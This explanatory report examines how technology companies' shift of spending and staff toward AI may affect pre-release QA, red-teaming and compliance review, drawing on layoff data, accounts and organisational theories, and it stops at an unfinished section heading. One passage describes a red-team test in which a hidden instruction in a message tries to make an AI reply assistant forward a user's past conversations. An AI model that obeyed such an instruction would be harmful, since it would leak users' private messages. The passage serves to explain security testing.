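# How shifting money and staff toward AI affects what technology companies test before release

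## What is tested before release, and who pays for it

Pre-release testing checks a product or AI model for ordinary software faults, ways that hostile users could abuse it, dangerous model abilities, and breaches of the law. The developer pays for most of this testing, which draws on the same salaries, computers and working time as development. Large technology companies now spend record sums on AI, and many have cut or moved staff at the same time. This shift may reduce testing, but it may also leave testing unchanged or even increase it, because companies now also use AI to run tests.

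### Quality assurance, red-teaming and compliance review

Quality assurance (QA) is testing whether software works as intended and whether a change has broken something that worked before. Suppose engineers give a messaging app a button that drafts replies with AI. Before release, someone has to confirm that users can still send a photo, block a contact and search old messages. This is called regression testing. CWDS's *Regression Test*, an entry in a California state government glossary, defines it as re-running earlier tests after a change. The set of tests tends to grow with each defect testers find, so companies often automate it.

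Product engineers, who write the code, test much of their own work. Dedicated testers plan and run further tests and report the faults. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, counted about 187,600 QA analysts and testers and about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, roughly one tester to nine developers. Those totals include banks and factories as well as software companies, and they are a poor measure of how much testing is done, because developers test too. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025 and the median tester $104,300, so the same testing probably costs more when a company gives it to developers, unless automation reduces the hours it takes.

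Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. To red-team the reply button, a tester might send a message with a hidden instruction to forward the user's last ten conversations to a stranger. The assistant fails if it obeys. Testers also test the model itself, the trained AI system underneath the product, for instance by asking it for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network.

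Organizations use the term "red-teaming" differently. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats it as third-party evaluation and as one part of software testing. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) applies it to the company's own staff, whose Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from "probing", in which specialists such as biologists try a model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helps. A broad sense that covers all of these is more useful for a question about resources, since testers need much the same things whoever employs them.

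People in many different roles do this work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers who took on red-teaming tasks, product managers and university researchers. Developers of the most advanced models also have safety teams, which study how a model could cause harm and test for it. These developers also bring in external testers, which are outside organisations that evaluate a model, usually with access the developer grants voluntarily.

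Compliance review checks a planned release against laws, regulators' orders and company policy. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) describes a programme that looks for privacy, safety and security concerns before launch and identifies the legal requirements that apply. A reviewer looking at the reply button would ask whether the company may send private messages to its servers for this purpose, how long it will keep them, and whether the rules differ for users under 18. Lawyers, privacy specialists and risk reviewers usually do this work. Meta (2025) reported that its privacy review covered an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month.

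Some of the cost falls outside testing and compliance budgets. Product teams at Meta set aside an average of six to eight weeks, twice a year, to plan privacy work, and their own departments pay for that time. Several parties pay for external testing. Taxpayers fund the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose mission, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models. Some decline, and the company says compensation never depends on the results.

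### From finished build to launch

The reply button is an example of how these checks fit together. The company and the feature are imaginary, and real companies differ in the order of the checks and in job titles.

When engineers finish a build, a version of the software that is ready to run, automated regression tests start at once. A failure typically blocks the build until somebody fixes the fault or overrides the check. Dedicated testers then try the feature by hand, on old phones and with a weak signal, and file the faults they find. A product manager decides which of these the team must fix before launch, which can wait, and whether to grant a delay if testers argue for one.

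Work on the model has been under way at the same time, and may have begun before anyone designed the button. The safety team and perhaps an external tester have an early version of it. The testing window is the time between testers getting a system and its release. It ends on the launch date even if they have not finished, unless someone moves the date. Meanwhile, compliance reviewers read a description of the feature, ask for changes, and decide whether to approve it. If company policy or a regulator's order requires their approval before launch, they can hold up the release on their own.

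The last step is a launch decision. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications that use the models go through central expert risk reviews and other launch forums. The company may then release the feature country by country and monitor it for problems. Some checking therefore happens on live users, so a company that relies more on monitoring after launch may test less beforehand without doing less checking in total.

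The power to stop a release usually belongs to people senior to those who run the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of AI companies, describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that recommends whether safeguards are good enough for deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a council that evaluates projects against the company's principles and advises the teams. External testers have even less power. They can report their findings, but OpenAI's published contract terms require its written approval before they publish their work.

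### The five parts of testing capacity

Testing capacity is the people, time, computing power, model access and authority available for pre-release testing. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains something close to an official list of these resources. Signatories to the chapter promise their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, information about it, time, computing budgets, staff and engineering support. Under a separate commitment on authority, the executive who monitors risk in a larger company must not also run the research or product work that may create it.

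Any of the five can shrink while the headline budget for testing stays the same.

A department's capacity to test can fall even if its headcount and payroll stay the same, because beginners may replace experienced testers or the same twenty people may take on twice as many products. The European code suggests three years of relevant work as one sign of a qualified evaluator. More than half of the practitioners whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had done red-teaming for less than a year, though the sample was small and the field is young. Ren and colleagues also note, from earlier research, that team reorganisations disrupt institutional memory and key working relationships. A company may also lose organisational slack, which is staff, time or money beyond what current output needs. Slack leaves somebody free to investigate if a tester finds something alarming a week before launch, though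 it can look like waste in a budget.

**Time.** An earlier launch date or a later handover to testers shortens the testing window without reducing the testing budget. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the terms on which outside evaluators work. It concluded that evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Better tools can also shorten the window. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, points out that managers can reasonably tighten schedules when AI completes a preliminary analysis in minutes. If the AI's help has also narrowed what the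 human analysts notice, the loss may not show in the finished analysis, and managers may tighten the schedule again. Using a formal model, the paper derives a minimum time below which the quality of the work is worse than people would have managed alone. It does not establish how often real companies allow less time than that.

A safety team with the same computing allowance as last year may underestimate this year's model by more than it underestimated the last one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. It allowed each attempt ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the allowance rose from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Larger token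 allowances raised scores substantially in several fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores at the large allowances. Some of the gain came from letting models submit answers repeatedly, in some runs after being told whether their last answer was right, and not from the extra tokens alone.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where testers can only put questions to a model and read its output, from white-box access, where they can also examine its internal workings and retrain it. Grey-box access lies in between. Testers with deeper access can find dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses. A developer can narrow access without cutting testers' pay, and it may have good reason to, since fuller access raises the risk that someone leaks or steals the model. Providing access also takes staff time, because employees have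 to set up the safeguards and supervise the testers. If a company moves those employees to other work, external testing could shrink even if no tester loses a job.

A company can make a reviewer's approval advisory, or have the reviewer report to the head of the product under review. Either change can reduce the reviewer's authority without costing any money, and the same people may go on running the same tests. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from research on disasters, argues that whether safety practices change a system's behaviour depends on the authority, incentives and decision-making structures around them.

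### Reallocation, and four separate claims

Reallocation means moving money, staff or computing power from one use to another within a company. Layoffs are its most visible form, but a layoff alone doesn't prove that the money went to another use. Much of the current shift is toward capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. Companies deduct this spending from profit over several years, as depreciation, but deduct salaries in full more or less immediately.

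Leaving posts unfilled attracts less notice and can have the same effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together up to 2035, but only about 18,500 net new jobs a year. More than four-fifths of the openings would therefore replace people who leave the occupation. A company that stops replacing testers who leave will shrink its testing staff without an announcement. Reassignment is even harder to see from outside, because a tester who moves to an AI product team stays on the payroll and total headcount does not change. Shifts in computing power are similarly hard to see, as when managers move processors from a safety team to a team that trains or serves models.

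An argument that the shift toward AI has made products less safe needs four claims, each with its own evidence:

1. Money moved. Company accounts, layoff notices and hiring records can support this claim.
2. Testing capacity shrank. Support for this has to come from facts about testers: their numbers and workloads, their testing windows, their computing allowance, their access, their power to delay a launch.
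3. Tests changed, so that the company ran fewer of them or different ones. Internal test records are the best source. System cards, the reports that developers publish on the tests they ran on a model and the results, are a partial substitute.
4. Harm followed. This takes a record of failures, plus some reason to think that the missing tests would have prevented them.

Claims about job cuts, tester numbers, the amount of testing and its effects each need their own evidence. A company might dismiss thousands of people and double its spending on data centres without cutting any testers. It might lose half its testers and run more tests than before, because software now does the repetitive ones. Counting tests doesn't show whether the automated ones find the same faults. A company might also drop a test that had never found anything, without harming anyone.

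Researchers who study organisations call some of these gaps "decoupling". Ren and colleagues apply the term to red-teaming in two senses: a company may adopt a safety policy without putting it into practice, or may carry out the practice faithfully and still miss the risks it was meant to find. The second possibility also means that a failure doesn't by itself show that testing was underfunded. Faults reached users long before the present spending on AI began, and a launch can go badly even when the testing team had all the staff and time it asked for.

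## What company accounts and layoff announcements show

Company accounts leave little doubt that money has moved toward AI. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported an S&P Global forecast that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure will reach $790 billion in 2026, almost double the $404 billion of 2025, and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Several of the companies spending this money have also cut thousands of jobs. It is much harder to tell from their accounts what happened to testing. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported research and development costs of $21.7 billion as a single line, with no separate figure for QA or safety testing.

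### The main restructurings

Meta has linked its job cuts to AI spending more openly than Amazon or Microsoft has. In April 2026 it told staff that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, wrote in the memo to staff that the cuts would help the company run more efficiently and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!*, an engineering society's digest of press coverage.

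Meta reassigned almost as many people as it laid off. Two days before the layoffs, Gale announced that 7,000 employees would move into groups working on AI products, as Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported. Some went to a new division called Applied AI Engineering. The Next Web (2026) described one of the division's two teams as responsible for task execution, data generation and evaluations, so some of the reassigned staff may now be testing models. They may equally be measuring how well a model writes code, which would do little for safety.

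Meta's published headcount was slow to reflect these changes. The company reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, only 1% fewer than a year earlier, but that figure still included about 8,000 people who were leaving. Without them, the total was about 67,500, down from 78,865 at the end of 2025. Total costs kept rising, which Chapman (2026), in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*, attributed to infrastructure and to pay, particularly for AI experts. By October, Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year.

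Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, together the largest workforce reduction in its history (Soper and Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts*). Beth Galetti, the senior vice president responsible for staff, told employees that Amazon was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". The company had also said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amazon's capital spending will rise from $128 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Most of the money is for AI data centres, though the total includes robots and satellites.

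Microsoft gave a similar explanation for its 2025 layoffs, which *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive* (Edwards, 2025) put at 15,000 by July. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, had told investors that the company was "reducing layers with fewer managers", according to Fortune (2025). In spring 2026 Microsoft planned to offer voluntary buyouts to about 8,750 US employees, and in July it cut around 4,800 more roles. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman told staff that AI was not replacing those roles, that more than 30% of eligible employees had taken the voluntary offer, and that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 people into new jobs over the past year. LeadDev's *Are Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta bankrolling AI with layoffs?* (2026) puts Microsoft's 2026 capital spending at $190 billion. About $25 billion of the increase reflects higher prices for memory chips and other components,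 so not all of the extra money buys more computing power.

Oracle has less cash to spare than these three. According to IEEE ComSoc, analysts expect its free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment) to be negative for three financial years in a row. OPB (2026), using state filings, named Oracle, Amazon and Meta among the companies behind more than 4,000 layoffs in Washington State's information sector by mid-May.

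In October 2026 Barclays, a British bank, announced plans to cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, to simplify its organisation and achieve "technology change efficiency driven by AI". Chapman reported that about 60% of the cuts would come from support functions, including developers. Barclays presented AI as a way to do the work with fewer people, whereas Gale had presented it as something Meta needed to pay for. Either kind of cut could include people who test software.

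### How payroll and data centres affect profit

A company pays for a data centre straight away, but depreciation delays most of the effect on profit. Spending less on salaries improves profit almost at once.

If Meta's 8,000 jobs cost an average of $400,000 a year each, including shares and benefits, cutting them would save $3.2 billion a year. That is only about 2.4% of a $135 billion capital budget. But if Meta wrote off that whole budget evenly over 5.5 years, the charge against profit would be about $24.5 billion a year, and the payroll saving would cover 13% of it.

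Published figures support much the same conclusion. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, estimated that the job cuts would save Meta $3 billion a year, or about $375,000 a job. Meta's depreciation and amortisation came to $6.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $25.4 billion, so the saving would cover roughly 12%. Most of that charge must come from assets that Meta bought before 2026, and this year's purchases will add to it. The quarterly charge was already $2 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $8 billion at an annual rate. The saving would offset more than a third of that increase. Quartz (2026) reported that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, had warned of a "significant acceleration in infrastructure expense growth".

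Profit does not benefit immediately, because Meta also recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs, equal to nearly five months of Mahaney's estimated saving. The cash saving is also smaller, because Meta pays its staff partly in shares.

Payroll cuts therefore cannot have paid for much of the building. Meta freed up far more money by halting share buybacks, on which it spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, and it borrowed another $24.9 billion in the second quarter alone. At Amazon, even if each of the 30,000 lost jobs had cost as much as Mahaney's estimate implies for Meta, the saving would be about $11 billion, or 5% of this year's capital spending.

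The delay in depreciation also explains how a company can report high profits while spending more cash than it takes in. Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter, its highest ever, while its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. Much of the cost of its data centres has not yet been deducted from its profits, and the deductions will continue for years even if Amazon stops building. Managers may therefore remain under pressure to save on salaries after the spending boom ends, and salaries are a large part of the cost of testing.

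### The dispute over why companies cut

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees that if the company invested more in one area it had "less capital to basically allocate to the other". His statement, Gale's memo and the reassignment of 7,000 people are together good evidence of reallocation at Meta. Mahaney also expected the company to reinvest the savings.

The evidence for Amazon and Microsoft is weaker. An Amazon spokesperson told LeadDev that AI was not the main driver of its cuts, and a Microsoft spokesperson spoke of investing in "people and technology together". LeadDev contrasted these statements with a memo in which Galetti wrote of shifting resources to Amazon's "biggest bets". Alan Cohen, an analyst at RationalFX, a currency-exchange comparison site, argued in the same article that the funding explanation is hard to disprove when companies are spending so much. It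 is also hard to prove, because money saved on salaries is pooled with revenue and borrowing, and outsiders cannot trace it to spending on data centres.

Other executives say that AI lets them do the same work with fewer people. Jack Dorsey of Block, a payments company, gave this reason for cutting more than 4,000 of over 10,000 jobs. Riemer (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami*, suggests that technology leaders are less sure than this. They expect AI to change how people build software but do not know how, so they cut staff, demand the same output and leave the remaining teams to work out how to produce it with AI. Riemer infers this from how technology companies usually behave under uncertainty and has no inside evidence for it. If Riemer is right, teams that must meet the same targets with fewer people may spend less time on testing before AI tools are ready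 to take it over.

Sceptics say that companies are correcting earlier overhiring and blaming AI, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called "AI washing". Meta had 86,482 employees at the end of 2022, nearly double its 2019 total, and Zuckerberg blamed overhiring when it cut more than 11,000 jobs that year, according to EMARKETER's *Meta moves 7,000 workers into AI projects as mass layoffs hit headcount*. Overhiring explains Meta's cuts in 2026 less well, because its revenue was falling in 2022 but grew by 26% in the third quarter of 2026. It is a better explanation for Snap, the owner of Snapchat, which has been making operating losses with 65% more staff than before the pandemic. Seth Robinson of CompTIA, an IT trade group, points out that technology hiring weakened in 2023, when few companies were able to use AI tools, and thinks that rising interest rates fit the timing better.

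Companies may also announce AI layoffs to please investors. "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear", the management scholar Peter Cappelli told CFO Brew. Block's shares rose more than 20% after it announced its layoffs, but Meta's slipped on the day of its announcement.

Companies can have several of these motives at once, and surveys only partly separate them. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of businesses with annual revenue of at least $250 million. Of these, 54% planned to fund AI by cutting costs and reducing headcount in selling, general and administrative work. Asked where the money was coming from, a quarter named savings on headcount or consultants, 46% named new budget that added to total spending, and only 4% named savings from AI they already used. The published answers add up to more than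 100%, so some businesses evidently draw on several sources. The results suggest that paying for AI through job cuts is common but far from universal, and that few companies have yet saved enough with AI to pay for more of it.

The Gartner survey is a rough guide to testing. Companies usually count lawyers and compliance staff as administrative, but a software company is likely to count its testers under research and development, outside the category Gartner asked about. Another common source, the monthly count of job cuts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, relies on the reasons employers give. Employers cited AI for 25% of US job cuts in March 2026, more than any other reason. The count cannot detect AI washing, in which companies blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

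### Which jobs went

US employers must give state officials advance notice of large layoffs, and these notices are the best public record of the jobs that companies cut. Amazon (2026) sent one to Virginia when it closed five grocery shops. For a shop in Fairfax, the notice lists 30 food production associates, 90 retail store associates and four managers. Notices like this give job titles and numbers at each site, but not what each person worked on or who will take over the work.

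The most useful layoff notices for this question come from Washington State, home to Amazon and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, has covered many of them. Software engineers are the largest group affected, and held 817 of the roughly 2,000 jobs that Microsoft cut there in May 2025, according to TechRadar's *Programmers bore the brunt of Microsoft’s layoffs in its home state*. Amazon's notice from early 2026 lists quality assurance jobs, along with security engineers and risk managers, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*.

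| Washington notice | Jobs | Roles that press reports name | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2025 | About 2,000 | 817 software engineers, 373 product managers, 218 technical programme managers | TechRadar |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | 305 | 67 software engineers; also product managers and legal staff | GeekWire |
| Amazon, October 2025 | 2,303 | More than 600 software engineers; also legal, tax and advertising sales staff | GeekWire, GeekWire |
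| Meta, October 2025 | 101 | Software engineers and AI researchers; also privacy specialists and compliance analysts | GeekWire |
| Amazon, early 2026 | 2,198 | Software engineers; also QA engineers, security engineers and risk managers | CRN |
| Amazon, mid-2026 | 57 | 16 software engineers; also investigation specialists and risk managers | GeekWire |

Neither GeekWire nor CRN gave the number of QA engineers in Amazon's early 2026 notice. Even that number would mean little without a count of the QA engineers Amazon employed before the layoffs. Developers far outnumber testers, so a company that cut both by the same percentage would list many developers and few testers. There seems to be no public, company-wide count of the testers, security staff or compliance reviewers that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft has lost since 2025.

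In its largest round of layoffs, Meta gave notice in May 2026 that it would cut 1,395 jobs in Washington, about 20% of its staff there, GeekWire reported. The cuts across the company reached cybersecurity staff and the integrity teams that remove harmful content, according to a Business Insider report cited by VCPost (2026). Here too, the reporting does not show what share of either group was cut, or whether the people who left checked products before release or monitored them afterwards.

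Cohen goes further and names manual testing and content moderation among the main sources of the money that companies move to AI, but LeadDev's article gives no figures to support this. In late 2025, however, Meta listed regulation and compliance among the areas where it was adding staff, according to VectorShift's summary of its results. At about the same time, Meta was cutting compliance analysts in its AI unit and replacing some risk reviewers with automated review.

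Job titles also don't show how much testing engineers do themselves. Microsoft lost some of that testing when it cut 817 software engineers, but outsiders can't tell how much. It also cut 373 product managers, who have a say in what gets fixed and whether a release is delayed. The layoff notices don't count Meta's 7,000 reassigned employees or its 6,000 unfilled vacancies. They can also overstate departures, since Amazon employees stay with the company if they find an internal transfer in time.

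## Theories of how budget pressure changes testing

Company accounts and layoff notices rarely show what happened to testing, so it helps to know what to look for. Economists, management scholars and safety researchers have described several ways that pressure on money or time could unintentionally weaken checks. Most of these theories come from factories, ferries and pay contracts, and only one is about AI. A rival view is that some spare capacity is waste, which a company can cut without losing anything.

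### How time and staff affect the chance of finding a flaw

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and testers find flaws of that kind at a constant rate. Each week of one tester's work then has the same chance of success, however long the search has already lasted. The chance of finding the flaw before release is:

1 − exp(−rate × testers × weeks)

Here exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. It gives the chance that the whole search fails, which shrinks by the same proportion with each extra week a tester spends searching.

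If testers make one such finding per 40 tester-weeks on average, ten testers have an 86% chance of finding the flaw in eight weeks but only a 22% chance in one week. Twenty testers have a 39% chance in one week, and it would take 80 to get back to 86%. A company could therefore double its testing staff, shorten the testing period from eight weeks to one, and be less than half as likely to find the flaw. People who tested OpenAI's models have described testing periods shrinking from months to days.

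Extra testing brings diminishing returns, so the same percentage cut reduces detection more on a small team. Over eight weeks, halving a team of 40 testers lowers the chance of detection from almost 100% to 98%, while halving a team of ten lowers it from 86% to 63%.

Flaws also differ in how long they take to find. If a flaw takes two tester-weeks on average instead of 40, ten testers will find it within a week 99% of the time. With a short testing window, a company mostly misses the flaws that take longer to find, which fits Charnock and colleagues' conclusion that rushed evaluators often find only obvious flaws. The formula probably overestimates what testers find in a short window, because they spend their first days learning the system, and a large team in a hurry may try the same ideas repeatedly.

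### Replacing testers with automated checks

An automated check can search for a known kind of flaw much faster than people can. If it only repeats existing tests, it may find almost no new kinds of flaw.

In a hypothetical example, a company replaces eight of its ten testers with an automated system. The system does the work of 80 testers on known kinds of flaw but finds no new kinds. The table is based on the assumptions that half of the flaws are of known kinds and that people find both kinds at the earlier rate of one per 40 tester-weeks.

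| Who tests | Window | Known kinds found | New kinds found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten testers | 1 week | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Two testers and automation | 1 week | 87% | 5% | 46% |
| Ten testers and automation | 1 week | 89% | 22% | 56% |
| Ten testers | 8 weeks | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Two testers and automation | 8 weeks | Nearly 100% | 33% | 66% |
| Ten testers and automation | 8 weeks | Nearly 100% | 86% | 93% |

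With a one-week window, replacing the eight testers with automation doubles the share of flaws found. With eight weeks, it lowers the share from 86% to 66%, because the testers have time to find most of the flaws themselves. Replacement finds more flaws overall if at least 21% of them are of known kinds in the one-week case, or about 80% in the eight-week case. Automation therefore looks best at companies that already give their testers too little time.

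For any single kind of flaw, detection improves or worsens depending on whether the software finds that kind faster or more slowly than the departing testers did together. Adding up flaws of different kinds can hide a serious loss. If a new kind of flaw does ten times as much harm as a known kind, the two remaining testers and their software prevent only 12% of the possible harm in the one-week case, compared with 22% for the original ten people.

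A near-zero rate of finding new kinds of flaw is a fair assumption for scripted regression tests. It is less safe for AI agents that devise their own tests. These agents may find new kinds of flaw at a useful rate, perhaps a better one than people do, but experiments are needed to compare them. The company could also keep all ten testers and have them use the time saved on repetitive checks to look for new kinds of flaw, which would improve detection of both familiar and new kinds.

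### Spare capacity as protection and as waste

Richard Cyert and James March described organisational slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom wants something in return for taking part. Slack is the gap between the company's resources and the "payments required to maintain the coalition", as quoted by Suzuki. It builds up in good years, when resources grow faster than people's demands, and cushions the company in bad years. Cyert and March saw no significant evidence that companies planned it.

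When resources become scarce, members of the coalition bargain again over who gets what. As Cyert and March noted in 1959, the demands that grew most in good times do not necessarily lose most in bad times. A testing team might therefore lose staff because it bargains badly, whether or not it had people to spare. The theory predicts that routine testing will continue much as before, but that nobody will have time to follow up surprises.

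The present shift toward AI does not quite fit this account, because Meta's revenue is growing quickly. Its managers created the scarcity by committing so much cash to data centres. Departments may still bargain over the remaining money much as the account describes.

Other scholars regard slack as a problem because spare resources let a company tolerate inefficiency and poor strategy for longer. Bradley et al. (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, trace this view to work such as Leibenstein (1969) and Jensen and Meckling (1976). Test suites may contain such waste, because few people have a reason to delete old tests. Two departments may also check the same feature. If two tests always catch the same flaws, a company can drop one without missing any more flaws. The detection formula supports a milder version of the argument, since the team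 of 40 lost very little when half its members left.

General research on slack, or spare capacity, suggests that it can both help and harm companies. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and proposed that both too much and too little slack can harm innovation, because slack gives people room to experiment but weakens discipline over their projects. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies and found that companies with more slack tended to perform better financially. This is evidence against the view that slack is pure waste, although successful companies can also afford more of it. Neither study measured testing, but they make it reasonable to ask, before judging a cut to a testing team, how much spare capacity the team had.

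### What managers measure and reward

A company's testing effort can fall even if it keeps all its testers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

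In the simplest version of the model, a worker does a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divides it between tasks however the employer asks. The employer then adds a bonus for the task that is easy to measure. Since the hours are interchangeable to the worker and only hours on the measured task earn extra money, the worker moves all of them to that task. If the neglected task is essential, the resulting work has no value, and the employer would have done better to pay only the fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail.

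When a developer both writes features and tests them, managers can see whether a feature shipped on time, but they can't easily see whether the developer spent an afternoon looking for a fault that may not have existed. Rewarding speed would lead the developer to spend less time looking for faults. Rewarding the number of tests may not help much, because easy tests count as much as hard ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom propose grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A separate testing team whose pay doesn't depend on launch dates comes close to this. A company does the opposite when it closes that team and gives its work to developers with launch targets, even if it sets aside the same hours for testing.

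The result depends on the two tasks competing for the worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus for one task can be more useful when doing it makes the other easier. This may be true of routine tests, which help developers change code without breaking it. It seems less likely to be true of red-teaming, where finding a flaw can delay the product.

### Small savings that add up

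To explain how ordinary decisions lead to accidents, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). The company fails financially if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, where an error or accident may occur.

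Managers ask for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures move work toward the third boundary, the limit of safe performance. Rasmussen compares the constant variation in people's methods to the random motion of gas molecules. Pressure to save money and effort steers that variation toward the boundary, so work can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should.

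Layers of protection can make this drift harder to notice. A developer may skip a test because the QA team will repeat it. The QA team may shorten its own check because the feature will launch in only one country at first, where the monitoring team can catch any problems. Skipping one check usually has no visible effect while the others still work, so each omission looks harmless. Rasmussen therefore expects layered defences to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates. In the analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, for example, people in separate departments had each made local savings without seeing the whole operation.

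Savings on testing can quickly add up to many more missed flaws. If three independent checks each miss 10% of flaws, one flaw in 1,000 gets past all of them. If one check weakens and misses 30%, three in 1,000 get through, an increase a company might not notice. If all three checks miss 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through.

Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins are a lasting solution, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they push back against the pressure. Rasmussen considers it more promising to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it. Operating close to a known limit may even be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably. For testing, this would mean finding out which flaws each check catches and telling the other teams when a check has weakened. This approach allows cuts if the people making them know what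 the remaining checks can catch.

The theory is too easy to apply after an accident. Almost any disaster has some earlier saving in its history, but so do many products that never failed. Evidence of drift is more convincing if somebody recorded it before the outcome was known.

### Why failures may come later

Cutting preventive work often looks successful at first. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from telecommunications to cars, to explain why companies abandon useful improvements. In its model, performance depends on the time people spend working and the capability of the process they use. Capability accumulates through training, maintenance and improvement, and declines through wear and changing designs.

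A manager who needs more output can ask people to skip maintenance. This immediately frees hours for production, while capability takes time to fall. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period". Later, the process gets worse, output drops below its target, and the manager asks for still more production time. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the "capability trap".

A test engineer might spend 32 hours a week running tests and eight hours repairing old tests and writing new ones, which is just enough to keep the test suite from deteriorating. If the engineer spends all 40 hours running tests, output rises by 25% immediately. But if each hour of testing becomes 3% less useful every month without maintenance, the gain is temporary. After six months, output is still slightly higher than before, so the change would look like a success at a half-yearly review. Output falls below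 the original level in the eighth month, and after a year it is 13% lower.

Managers may draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands six more hours' worth of results a week from each employee. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees only the six-hour gain, concludes that people had been slacking, and so overstates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. Managers are more likely to make this mistake if employees hide the shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because everyone concealed known defects in the hope that somebody else's would come to light first.

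One of the cases resembles what companies now hope to do with AI. A manufacturer spent millions on a new development process with better design software, and launched many extra projects because it expected productivity to rise. Engineers said they had no time to learn the tools while also doing their normal work. The effort had little impact in most cases, and managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. A company that cuts testers before its AI testing tools are ready could run into the same difficulty, even if the tools themselves are good.

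Repenning and Sterman cite studies in which simple processes took a few months to improve and complex ones, such as product development, took several years. If decline is similarly slow, a year without visible problems after layoffs is weak evidence that testing has not deteriorated. The delay also makes the theory harder to check, because many other things can go wrong in the meantime.

### Pressure from rivals

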